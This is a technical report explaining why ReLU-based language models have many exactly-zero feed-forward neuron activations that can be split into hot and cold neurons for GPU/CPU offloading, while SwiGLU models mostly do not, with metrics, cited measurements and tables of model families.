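# Activation sparsity in large language models: why ReLU models split into hot and cold neurons and SwiGLU models mostly do not

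## Background: feed-forward layers, activation functions and limited GPU memory

Activation sparsity is the share of a neural network's neurons that are inactive for a given token, averaged over tokens and layers. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a large language model writes text by predicting one token after another. In some of these models, most neurons in the feed-forward layers, which hold the bulk of the model's weights, output exactly zero for any given token, and a small group of neurons produces much of the nonzero output. An inference engine (the software that runs a trained model) can then keep the frequently active, or "hot", neurons on the graphics processor (GPU) and leave the rest, the "cold" neurons, to the ordinary processor (CPU), which makes a model too large for the GPU's memory run much faster.

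How well this works depends on the activation function inside each neuron. Models that use ReLU, which turns every negative input into zero, suit the method. Most current models gain far less because they use SwiGLU, a smoother function that almost never produces an exact zero. Researchers disagree about whether to skip the weakest neurons in those models anyway, retrain the models, or train different ones from the start.

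### A feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, turning an input vector x of d numbers into an output vector of the same size. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, d is 4,096. Each feed-forward layer computes its output through a larger set of hidden units, called neurons. There are typically 4d of them, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

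Neuron i has a row of input weights uᵢ and a column of output weights oᵢ, each d numbers long. Leaving out small constant terms, the layer computes

y = Σᵢ f(uᵢ · x) oᵢ

The dot product uᵢ · x measures how well the input matches the neuron's input weights. The activation function f turns the dot product into the neuron's output. The layer multiplies each column oᵢ by its neuron's output and adds up the results.

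In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) wrote the layer in this form and studied what activates individual neurons. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer ReLU model and gave annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron's fragments all ended in a range of times, and another's were about television shows. Such specialisation could explain why many neurons are off for a given token. However, the evidence covers only each neuron's strongest activations, and a typical input still activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer of the same model.

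Most newer models use a gated feed-forward layer. Each neuron gets a second row of input weights, gᵢ, and the layer computes

y = Σᵢ f(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) oᵢ

The activation function now acts only on the "gate" value gᵢ · x. The neuron's output is the result multiplied by the "up" value uᵢ · x.

An ungated layer with 4d neurons of 2d weights each has 8d² weights, while the attention layer beside it has 4d². Geva and colleagues use this count to show that feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. A gated neuron has 3d weights, so a gated layer with the same number of weights has a third fewer neurons. *Kairox* (Jiang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an inference engine for personal computers, puts the feed-forward share at about 70%. Its figure for LLaMA-3 8B, 72.4% without the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors, looks too low. The model's dimensions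 give about 81%, which is higher than two-thirds because its designers shrank the attention layers.

### Which activation functions output zero

Four activation functions are relevant to this report. In their formulas, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below x. Both sigmoid and Φ rise smoothly from 0 to 1.

| Function | Formula | x = −4 | x = −1 | x = 0.5 | x = 3 |
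|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, x)² | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 9 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | −0.0001 | −0.159 | 0.346 | 2.996 |
| SiLU (or Swish) | x · sigmoid(x) | −0.072 | −0.269 | 0.311 | 2.858 |

ReLU outputs exactly zero for both negative inputs, but SiLU does not, and its output at −1 is similar in size to its output at 0.5. GELU behaves much like SiLU. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) motivated it as the average result of a random on-off switch that multiplies the input by one with probability Φ(x) and by zero otherwise. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, approximates GELU as x · sigmoid(1.702x), which is SiLU with a steeper sigmoid.

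Gated layers take their names from the function in the gate. With ReLU the layer is a ReGLU layer, and with SiLU it is a SwiGLU layer:

ReGLU neuron output: max(0, gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x)

SwiGLU neuron output: SiLU(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x)

### What a zero saves

When a neuron's output is exactly zero, its term in the sum is zero whatever the column oᵢ contains, so the machine can skip reading those d output weights without changing the layer's result. A ReGLU layer can save more. If the gate value is zero, the neuron's output is zero whatever the up value is, so the machine can skip uᵢ as well as oᵢ. With d = 4,096 and two bytes per weight, each row or column takes about 8 kilobytes, so a zero gate avoids reading about 16 of the neuron's 24 kilobytes.

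The remaining 8 are the gate weights, which the machine has to read to compute the gate, even when the result is zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) estimate that computing the gate takes roughly a third of the layer's computation. An engine can avoid most of that too if it has a predictor, a small extra network that guesses, before the layer runs, which neurons will be active. Predictors also take memory and time, and a wrong guess can drop a neuron that was needed.

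None of this holds exactly for SwiGLU. A gate output of −0.072 still multiplies the up value and contributes to the sum, so skipping that neuron changes the layer's output, though perhaps only slightly.

### Why memory limits the speed of generation

Skipping multiplications by zero helps because the processor doesn't have to read the corresponding weights from memory. The multiplication itself takes little work. A conventional ("dense") model uses every weight once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, that is about one arithmetic operation per byte read. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of one to two.

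GPUs can do far more arithmetic than that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU that can perform 312 trillion operations a second but read only 2 trillion bytes, a ratio of 156 to one. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits. Reading it at 2 TB a second limits a single stream of text to about 14 tokens a second and leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that the model fits on one A100, which it would not. The imbalance has been growing for years. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

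While reading the user's prompt, the machine processes all the prompt's tokens at once, so it uses each weight it loads for many tokens. Data centres get a similar effect during generation by raising the batch size, the number of sequences a machine processes together. Someone running a model at home usually sends one request at a time, so the batch size is one and the machine has to read all the weights again for each new token.

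On a home computer, the weights may also not fit in GPU memory. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model with 13 billion parameters needs more than 26 GB at 16 bits, while the RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card, has 24 GB. Its successor, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page, which is enough for that model but not for one with 30 billion parameters at 16 bits. Storing weights in fewer bits reduces the memory needed, but a 66-billion-parameter model still needs about 40 GB at 4 bits per weight, according to *PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2024), which presents an engine that splits neurons into hot and cold.

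The usual remedy is offloading, which keeps part of the model in CPU memory or on flash storage. CPU memory is large but slow, and the PCIe link to the GPU is slower still. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* lists the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth as 1.8 TB a second, 78% higher than the previous generation's, so the RTX 4090's is about 1 TB a second. The CPU memory speed below comes from Song and colleagues' test machine, and the link speed comes from Jiang and colleagues' machine.

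| Route | Speed (GB per second) | Time to move 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory, RTX 4090 | about 1,000 | 1 ms |
| CPU memory, high-end PC | 67.2 | 15 ms |
| PCIe 4.0 link, neurons in groups of 32 | 22.8 | 44 ms |
| PCIe 4.0 link, one neuron at a time | 5.8 | 172 ms |

That link has a theoretical speed of 32 GB a second. Small, scattered transfers leave most of that speed unused, which is a drawback for any method that fetches individual neurons.

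Song and colleagues could fit 37% of a 30-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090, which left about 38 GB of weights in CPU memory. Sending those weights to the GPU would take about 1.7 seconds for every token. If the CPU instead does the arithmetic on them and sends over only the resulting vector, it needs at least 560 milliseconds to read them. In their tests, llama.cpp, a widely used engine that leaves whole layers to the CPU, took around 600 milliseconds per token, close to that bound. An A100 with room for the whole model took 45 milliseconds. When Song and colleagues tried an engine that fetches weights to the GPU on demand, the transfers took up over 99.5% of the running time.

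Computing with weights on the CPU is faster than sending them to the GPU, and overall speed depends on how many weights the CPU has to use for each token. That number can be small if most of the CPU's neurons are inactive most of the time.

Mixture-of-experts models also skip weights, but more coarsely. They replace each feed-forward layer with many separate blocks, called experts (256 in DeepSeek-V3), and use only a few of them for each token. This reduces the number of weights read per token, but the unused experts must still be stored, so Ma and Patterson count the design among the trends that make inference harder.

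### From ReLU to SwiGLU

The original 2017 transformer used ReLU in ungated feed-forward layers, and GELU later became a common alternative. The change that matters most for sparsity was the addition of gates to these layers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020). Dauphin and colleagues had already used gates in convolutional language models. Shazeer compared several activation functions in transformers with and without a gate. To keep all the models the same size, the gated layers had 2,048 neurons and the ungated ones had 3,072. Each model trained for 524,288 steps on filling in missing stretches of text.

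He scored them by negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, averaged over tokens. Perplexity is e raised to that number. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. The negative log-likelihoods on text held out of training were:

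| Activation function | Ungated layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 (ReGLU) |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 (GEGLU) |
| SiLU | 1.683 | 1.636 (SwiGLU) |

Replacing plain ReLU with SwiGLU lowered log-perplexity by 0.041, which cut perplexity by 4%, from about 5.35 to 5.13. Most of that improvement came from the gate, since ReGLU, which adds a gate but keeps ReLU and its exact zeros, lowered log-perplexity by 0.032. In layers without a gate, the smooth functions did slightly worse than ReLU.

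The remaining 0.009 between ReGLU and SwiGLU is hard to separate from chance. Shazeer trained each design only once at full length, and the standard deviation for SwiGLU in shorter repeated runs was 0.010. The shorter runs showed the same gap, so a small advantage may well be real. Results were mixed after fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks. ReGLU had the higher average on the GLUE benchmark (84.67 against 84.36), while SwiGLU had the higher average on the harder SuperGLUE (74.56 against 73.66). This evidence gave designers who wanted a gate little reason to avoid ReLU, and no strong reason to prefer it unless they wanted sparsity.

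Shazeer offered no explanation for the gains and credited them to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Developers adopted SwiGLU anyway. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen among the model families that use it, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma models use a GELU gate. Szatkowski and colleagues describe gated layers with SiLU or GELU as the norm for modern language models, and observe that such models have many values near zero but none exactly zero. Counting the inactive neurons in these models therefore requires choosing how close to zero an output must be to count as inactive.

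## How inactive neurons are counted, and which model families have them

The count for a SwiGLU model depends on that choice, so one paper can report 0% sparsity for a Llama model while another reports 70% for a similar model, and both can be right. Neither percentage shows whether the same neurons are active from one token to the next, which matters for splitting a model between GPU and CPU.

### Exact zeros

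Let zᵢ(t) be the output of neuron i for token t. For a layer with N neurons, the exact-zero sparsity for that token is

S(t) = (number of neurons with zᵢ(t) = 0) / N

A model's exact-zero sparsity, S, is the average of S(t) over the tokens of some test text and over the model's feed-forward layers.

In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted how many neuron outputs were exactly zero, with no threshold, in Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model that uses squared ReLU. They counted exact zeros because they wanted to save memory during training by storing only the nonzero outputs. On 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens of web text, 92.73% of outputs were zero on average. Each feed-forward layer has 21,504 neurons, so about 1,560 of them were active for a typical token.

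Sparsity varied little between texts, and the least sparse of the 256 sequences still averaged 91.76%. It varied more between layers, with averages from 86.5% to 97.2% among those that Zhu and colleagues list. They counted inactive neurons after squaring the outputs, and warn that squaring can turn a tiny positive number into zero because computers store numbers with limited precision. This can't have added much to the count, since in the 16-bit format they used, only outputs below roughly 10⁻¹⁹ would become zero when squared.

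A ReLU model starts training with about 50% sparsity, because random initial weights make about half of a layer's inputs to ReLU negative. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) tracked a ReLU version of T5-Base, a Google language model, through training. By the end, only about 3% of outputs were nonzero on average, and no layer had more than 12%, although nothing in the training objective rewarded zeros. To test whether sparsity reflects meaningful structure in the labels, they also trained an image model on entirely random labels. Fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. They suspect that the training process itself pushes activations down.

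*Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) compares two gated models of 1.5 billion parameters, trained with the same architecture and data, one using SiLU and the other ReLU. With ReLU, 94.8% of the gate outputs were exactly zero, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU. Each model has 28 layers of 8,960 neurons, so the SiLU model averaged about one zero across all its layers for every two tokens.

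### Activation frequency

The measure above fixes a token and counts neurons. Fixing a neuron and counting tokens gives its activation frequency:

fᵢ = (number of tokens with zᵢ(t) ≠ 0) / (number of tokens)

Neurons with a high activation frequency fᵢ are called hot, and those with a low one are called cold. The average of fᵢ over all neurons is 1 − S, where S is the sparsity, so sparsity determines the average frequency but not how widely the frequencies vary.

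Neurons in the same layer can differ greatly in how often they activate. Li and colleagues measured how often each neuron in the first layer of a trained T5-Base activated over 409,600 token positions. A few neurons were active about half the time, while 93.5% were active less than a tenth of the time. The least active neuron activated on about one token in 100,000. They report that the other layers looked similar.

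None of those neurons was "dead", meaning inactive for every token. Dead neurons can inflate a sparsity figure. In the ReLU model that Lomeli and colleagues trained, a large fraction of the gate rows had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average length, and the researchers consider these neurons dead. They account for some of the model's 94.8% sparsity, but a developer could delete them permanently instead of deciding for each token whether to skip them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a related pattern in a model with 120 billion parameters. In some layers, the input and output weights of certain neurons shrank towards zero together as training went on.

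### Skew

Skew is how unequally activations are spread over neurons. To measure it, researchers sort the neurons from most to least frequently active and add up the frequencies. The share of all activations that comes from the k most active neurons is

C(k) = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

Plotting C(k) against k/N gives a cumulative curve. A common summary is the share of neurons at which the curve reaches 80%. This share would be 80% if every neuron were active equally often, and it is smaller when activity is more skewed.

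Song and colleagues found that in one feed-forward layer of OPT-30B, a ReLU model from Meta, 26% of neurons accounted for 80% of activations. Across the whole model, 17% of neurons did. The whole-model figure is lower because activity also varies between layers. In the first 24 of OPT-30B's 48 layers, fewer than 1% of neurons were active, so most of the model's activations came from the other 24. Skew figures are therefore comparable only if they cover the same scope, such as a single layer or a whole model.

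Two layers can have the same sparsity but very different skew. If two layers have ten neurons each, and each token activates two neurons in each layer, both layers are 80% sparse.

| Token | Active neurons in layer A | Active neurons in layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 5 and 6 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 7 and 8 |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | 9 and 10 |

Suppose also that the GPU has room for two neurons from each layer. In layer A, neurons 1 and 2 account for 100% of activations, so the GPU can compute every active neuron. In layer B, every neuron is active for a fifth of the tokens, and any two neurons the GPU holds account for only 20% of activations.

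Layer B still benefits from being sparse. If the GPU holds the k most active neurons and the engine knows in advance which neurons will be active, the CPU has to compute, on average,

N × (1 − S) × (1 − C(k))

neurons per token. That is zero for layer A and 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for layer B. If the engine computed every neuron, active or not, the CPU would have to compute all eight that it holds. Sparsity reduces the total amount of work, and skew determines how much of the remainder can go to the GPU.

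Song and colleagues report a sparsity of 97% for OPT-30B. With the most active 17% of neurons on the GPU, the CPU handles 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.6%, of the model's neurons for each token, according to the formula.

Skew also requires sparsity. A neuron can be active on at most 100% of tokens, so the neurons that account for 80% of activations must make up at least 0.8 × (1 − S) of all neurons, where S is the sparsity. If S is zero, every neuron is active on every token, and no neuron is hotter than another.

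### Groups of tokens

When an engine processes several tokens together, it can skip a neuron's weights entirely only if the neuron is inactive for all of them. Union sparsity is the share of neurons for which this is true:

U = (number of neurons with zᵢ(t) = 0 for every token t in the group) / N

For the five tokens in the table, union sparsity is 80% in layer A and zero in layer B. If all neurons in a layer with sparsity S were active equally often and independently from token to token, the union sparsity for n tokens would be about Sⁿ. With 97% sparsity, that gives 78% for eight tokens and 38% for 32. Union sparsity in real layers can be higher because the same neurons are often active for many tokens. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) studied this effect as "aggregated sparsity" in *ReLU Strikes Back* and found that ReLU models reuse many of the neurons that earlier tokens activated.

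### Outputs that are small but not zero

All of these measures need a rule for when a neuron counts as active. Counting every nonzero output as active works for ReLU but not for SwiGLU, where it would make S about zero and remove all skew. The alternative is to ignore outputs smaller in magnitude than some cutoff. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) describes one expert in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a SwiGLU model from Alibaba, where about 55% of the activation outputs lay between −0.003 and 0.003. A cutoff of 0.003 would make that expert about 55% sparse instead of about 0%.

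The cutoff also affects how unevenly activity is spread across neurons. At 95% sparsity in the same expert, the average neuron was active 235 times in the test text, or for 5% of tokens. Fewer than ten neurons were active more than 2,000 times, or for over 42% of tokens. This unevenness appears only after someone has chosen a cutoff. It also doesn't show that the busiest neurons account for most of the activations, because so few neurons were that active.

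In a gated layer, a cutoff on the gate alone can drop neurons that contribute more than the ones it keeps. If one neuron has a gate value of −1 and an up value of 4, SiLU turns the −1 into −0.269, and multiplying by 4 gives an output of about −1.08. If another has a gate value of 3 and an up value of 0.1, its activated gate is 2.858, but its output is only 0.29. Ranking by the size of the activated gate would drop the first neuron before the second, although the first contributes more unless its column of output weights has a much smaller norm.

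Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *ReLU² Wins* by measuring a neuron's whole contribution to the layer's output. Neuron i adds the vector nᵢ(t) = zᵢ(t) oᵢ, where oᵢ is its column of output weights. They call the length of this vector, ‖nᵢ(t)‖, the neuron's output magnitude, and count the neuron as inactive if it is below a threshold ε.

To choose ε, they measure how much the layer's output y(t) loses when all the inactive neurons are dropped. They call this the cumulative errors of tail truncation, or CETT:

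CETT(t) = ‖ sum of nᵢ(t) over neurons with ‖nᵢ(t)‖ < ε ‖ / ‖y(t)‖

A CETT of 0.2 means that the missing part is a fifth as long as the layer's full output. Zhang and colleagues set an upper limit for the average CETT, take candidate thresholds from the distribution of output magnitudes, and use binary search to find the largest one that stays within the limit. The sparsity is the share of neurons below that threshold. Because neurons in later layers tend to have larger outputs, limiting the error rather than the magnitude makes layers and models easier to compare.

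In LLaMA-2 7B, dropping the weakest 70% of neurons gave an average CETT of only 0.2. This is partly because most of the dropped neurons had very small outputs, and partly because output vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel or add up slowly. For example, a hundred vectors of length 0.01 at right angles to one another have a sum of length 0.1 rather than 1.

CETT has two limitations. It measures the error in one layer, which may not match how much the quality of the model's text drops. It also requires computing every neuron to find the output magnitudes, so it shows how many neurons an engine could skip but doesn't by itself save any work.

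Szatkowski and colleagues start from the quality of the model's answers instead. Their "top-p" rule takes a vector v of N values, such as the outputs z₁ to z_N, and keeps the smallest set K of entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total:

sum of |vⱼ| over j in K ≥ p × (sum of all |vⱼ|)

The sparsity is the share of entries that the rule sets to zero, 1 − |K|/N. For example, ten outputs might have absolute values of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 10. With p = 0.9, the rule keeps the first three and the sparsity is 70%. With p = 0.95, it keeps the first four and the sparsity is 60%.

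Szatkowski and colleagues apply the same p to every layer, test the model, and repeat with other values of p. The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly may fall to 59.4% but no lower. Critical sparsity measures functional sparsity, the share of neurons or values that a model can do without for a given token. It varied considerably among their nine tasks, although it tended to rise with model size.

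Top-p needs no calibration text, because its cutoff adjusts to each token. When applied to the neurons' outputs, however, it leaves out the lengths of the columns oᵢ, which Zhang and colleagues' measure includes. Szatkowski and colleagues also apply top-p to other vectors, including the layer's input. Setting one input value to zero removes one weight from each row of input weights but does not remove any neuron, so an input sparsity of 60% does not mean that 60% of neurons are inactive.

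### Why published figures are hard to compare

A table in Song and colleagues' PowerInfer paper mixes two of these definitions. The caption explains both, but anyone who copies only the percentages will lose the distinction.

| Model | Activation function | Reported sparsity | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | ReLU | 97% | Neurons with an output of exactly zero |
| LLaMA2-13B | SwiGLU | 43% | Neurons the model can skip with less than a 1% effect on perplexity |
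| Yi-34B | SwiGLU | 53% | Neurons the model can skip with less than a 1% effect on perplexity |

The two SwiGLU models would have about 0% inactive neurons if only exact zeros counted. OPT-30B would have at least 97% under the perplexity rule, because skipping a neuron whose output is zero changes nothing. The ReLU model's share of inactive neurons is therefore higher than LLaMA2-13B's under both definitions, by about 97 percentage points when counting exact zeros and at least 54 under the perplexity rule.

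The remaining work depends on the share of neurons that are active, so the difference is larger than the percentages may make it seem. That share is 3% in OPT-30B and 57% in LLaMA2-13B, which is 19 times as large. By the limit given earlier, at least 46% of LLaMA2-13B's neurons are needed to produce 80% of its activations, however skewed the activations are, compared with at least 2.4% for OPT-30B.

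Figures for the same model can conflict. Song and colleagues list 97% for OPT-30B in their table, but just before it they cite about 80% from the earlier paper *Deja Vu*. The 97% is closer to what Mirzadeh and colleagues measured in three smaller OPT models, which was 96% to 97%.

Results can differ even more under functional measures. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 7B could skip 70% of its neurons with a loss of about 1% on a set of benchmarks. Song and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter version could skip 43% with a 1% limit on the increase in perplexity. Model size is unlikely to explain the gap, since larger models usually tolerate more sparsity. The choice of test is a more likely explanation, because accuracy on a multiple-choice question changes only if the model picks a different answer, while perplexity reflects even small shifts in the probabilities. The two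 groups may also have chosen the neurons to skip in different ways.

A count of activation sparsity in a mixture-of-experts model should include only the neurons in the experts chosen for each token, because the neurons in the other experts are idle for a different reason. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 128 experts per layer and uses four of them for each token. About 97% of its expert neurons are therefore idle for any given token, the same percentage as in OPT-30B. In gpt-oss-120b, the cause is the router, a small component that chooses the experts, rather than the activation function. Within the four chosen experts, almost every neuron has a nonzero output.

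### Which models have exact zeros

Counting exact zeros is the only one of these methods that gives nearly the same answer whoever applies it, so it is the best basis for comparing model families. Mirzadeh and colleagues counted zeros in the inputs to the last multiplication of each feed-forward layer, on Wikipedia text. The table combines their results with those of other groups, which used different texts.

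| Model | Activation function | Exact-zero sparsity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3B to 6.7B | ReLU | 96–97% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
| OPT-30B | ReLU | 97% | Song and colleagues |
| T5-Base, original design | ReLU | about 97% | Li and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Squared ReLU | 93% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162M | Squared ReLU | 82% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Falcon-7B | GELU | 1% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
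| Llama 7B | SwiGLU | 0% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |

The models fall into two groups, with no model between 1% and 82%. Falcon's 1% is probably a rounding effect. The output of its activation function, GELU, shrinks so quickly for large negative inputs that a computer can round it to zero, whereas SiLU's shrinks more slowly.

But not every ReLU model reaches 97% sparsity. The one that Geva and colleagues studied was only 50% to 90% sparse. Retraining models to use ReLU also gives uneven results. Falcon reached 94%, but Llama reached only 62%. Modded-NanoGPT, a small model that hobbyists and researchers use for speed competitions, levelled off at 82%.

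A model's family name does not reliably indicate its activation function either. The original T5 used ReLU, but T5 v1.1 has a GELU gate, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. The 97% in the table does not apply to T5 v1.1.

Most open-weight models released in 2025 and 2026 use activation functions that do not produce exact zeros for inactive neurons. *Prox* (2026), a paper on skipping neurons without retraining, describes SwiGLU as still the most widely adopted gated design and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) reports that the experts in the DeepSeek-V3 architecture use SwiGLU.

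| Family | Function in the feed-forward layers | Exact zeros for negative inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Mistral | SwiGLU | No |
| Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | SwiGLU | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SwiGLU | No |
| Kimi K2 | SwiGLU | No |
| Kimi K3 | SiTU-GLU | No |
| gpt-oss | Modified SwiGLU | No |
| Gemma | GELU gate | No, apart from Gemma 3n's sparse layers |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Squared ReLU | Yes |

OpenAI calls its version of SwiGLU in gpt-oss "unconventional" because it includes clamping and a residual connection. Clamping keeps values within a set limit, so it should affect the largest values and not create zeros.

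Kimi K3 has moved away from standard SwiGLU, but not towards sparsity. Its developer, Moonshot, released the weights on July 27, 2026, according to Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the activation function as SiTU-GLU. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-MoE K3*, give its formula. For a gate value G and an up value U, a neuron's output is

[4 tanh(G/4) × sigmoid(G)] × [25 tanh(U/25)]

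Tanh is close to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones. For small values, the formula is therefore almost the same as SwiGLU, but the gate part can't exceed 4 and the up part can't exceed 25. Negative gate values still produce nonzero outputs. The gate part is −0.263 at G = −1 (−0.269 for SiLU) and −0.055 at G = −4 (−0.072 for SiLU). Moonshot's next release, K3.1 Pro, replaced the attention mechanism in 24 of the 93 layers, which does not affect the feed-forward layers' activation function.

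Nemotron 3 is the main exception among recent families. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) specifies squared ReLU for the mixture-of-experts layers of a 31.6-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA describes the 120-billion-parameter Super as a scaled-up version of Nano's architecture, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model with the same architecture as Super, so both larger models probably use squared ReLU too.

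The Nemotron 3 models may not match Nemotron-H's 93%. Nemotron-H has ordinary feed-forward layers, in which many neurons are irrelevant to any given token. In Nemotron 3, a router first selects experts that suit the token, so a larger share of the neurons inside them may be active.

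## The case for splitting ReLU models into hot and cold neurons

The best evidence for splitting a model between GPU and CPU comes from ReLU models, because their activations are sparse and skewed, and a small network can predict which neurons will be active. Song and colleagues built PowerInfer around these properties. On a PC with a $2,000 graphics card, it ran a 30-billion-parameter ReLU model at 82% of the speed of a $20,000 data-centre GPU.

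### Why training makes ReLU neurons inactive

Li and colleagues use gradients to explain why the share of active neurons in a ReLU model starts to fall from its initial 50%. A gradient measures how much the loss (the model's error on its training task) changes when a quantity increases. If the gradient for a neuron's input is positive, increasing that input would increase the loss, so training pushes the input down.

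They consider a simplified network that ends with a ReLU and one layer of output weights. Let pᵢ be the input to the ReLU in neuron i, and oᵢ the neuron's column of output weights. The network's output is

y = Σᵢ max(0, pᵢ) oᵢ

Suppose the target is a vector q and the loss is half the squared distance between the two, ½‖y − q‖². For a neuron k that is active, so that pₖ is positive, the gradient is

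(y − q) · oₖ = pₖ ‖oₖ‖² + Σᵢ≠ₖ max(0, pᵢ) (oᵢ · oₖ) − q · oₖ

At the start of training, the output weights are random, with an average of zero, and unrelated to each other or to the target. The second term is zero on average because random columns are as likely to point in opposite directions as in the same one, and the third is zero on average for the same reason. This leaves the first term, which is always positive, so training tends to push pₖ down.

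An untrained neuron adds a random vector to the output. The vector is as likely to point away from the target as towards it, so on average it only adds error, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to lower the neuron's activation.

Language models use a different loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct token. The gradient is then

Σₘ πₘ oₖₘ − q · oₖ

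where πₘ is the model's probability for token m, and oₖₘ is the amount by which neuron k raises or lowers that token's score per unit of its own output. The second term is again zero on average. The first is positive on average because the neuron influences the probabilities. Where oₖₘ is positive, the neuron raises πₘ, so positive entries get more weight in the sum than negative ones. For example, if a neuron with an output of 1 adds 1 to the score of one token and subtracts 1 from the score of the only other token, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. The sum is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, and it would be the same if the two tokens swapped places.

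Once pₖ falls below zero for a token, the neuron outputs exactly zero and its gradient is zero too, so that token no longer changes the neuron's weights.

The proof holds only at the start of training. After the first update, the output weights depend on the targets, so the terms that averaged to zero may no longer do so. The proof also covers only the last layers of a network, whereas a transformer has feed-forward layers throughout. It therefore explains why sparsity begins to rise, but not why it ends near 97% in some models and 82% in others.

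Experiments suggest that sparsity comes from the training process rather than from structure in the data, although the data affects how sparse a model becomes. When Li and colleagues trained an image model on pictures made of random pixels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. They also trained a model on an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that it never saw the same example twice and had nothing to learn or memorise. Its middle layers were denser than those of a model trained on real images, but still had only about 10% to 20% of their neurons active.

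Sparsity also rises early in training in more recent models. Zhu and colleagues measured Modded-NanoGPT, the small squared-ReLU model, every 300 training steps and found its sparsity rose rapidly from about 50%. Sparsity also persists through further training. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model to answer questions, the share of active neurons in each layer changed little.

### More training data, fewer active neurons

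In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) studied how sparsity develops over a long training run. They trained gated models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, one with ReLU and one with SiLU at each size. To compare the two functions fairly, they measured sparsity as the share of neurons dropped when removing the weakest ones raised perplexity by 1%, instead of counting exact zeros. They used the same CETT limit in every layer to decide which neurons to drop.

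For ReLU models, the share of active neurons after training on D billion tokens fits the curve

A(D) = exp(−c D^α + b) + A₀

where c, α and b are constants fitted to each model, and A₀ is the share that would remain active after unlimited training. In a larger ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, the fitted values are c = 0.000156, α = 1.53, b = −3.46 and A₀ = 0.0648. According to the curve, 9.6% of neurons were active after 10 billion tokens, 9.1% after 100 billion, 7.7% after 300 billion and 6.5% after 800 billion, roughly where training ended. The last figure is already close to the limit, so still more data would have made little difference.

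In SiLU models, by contrast, the share of active neurons rises with more training data, following A(D) = A₀ − c/D^α. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the curve gives 32% after 10 billion tokens and 38% after 100 billion. Across all model sizes, the fitted limits were 6% to 8% for ReLU and 38% to 41% for SiLU.

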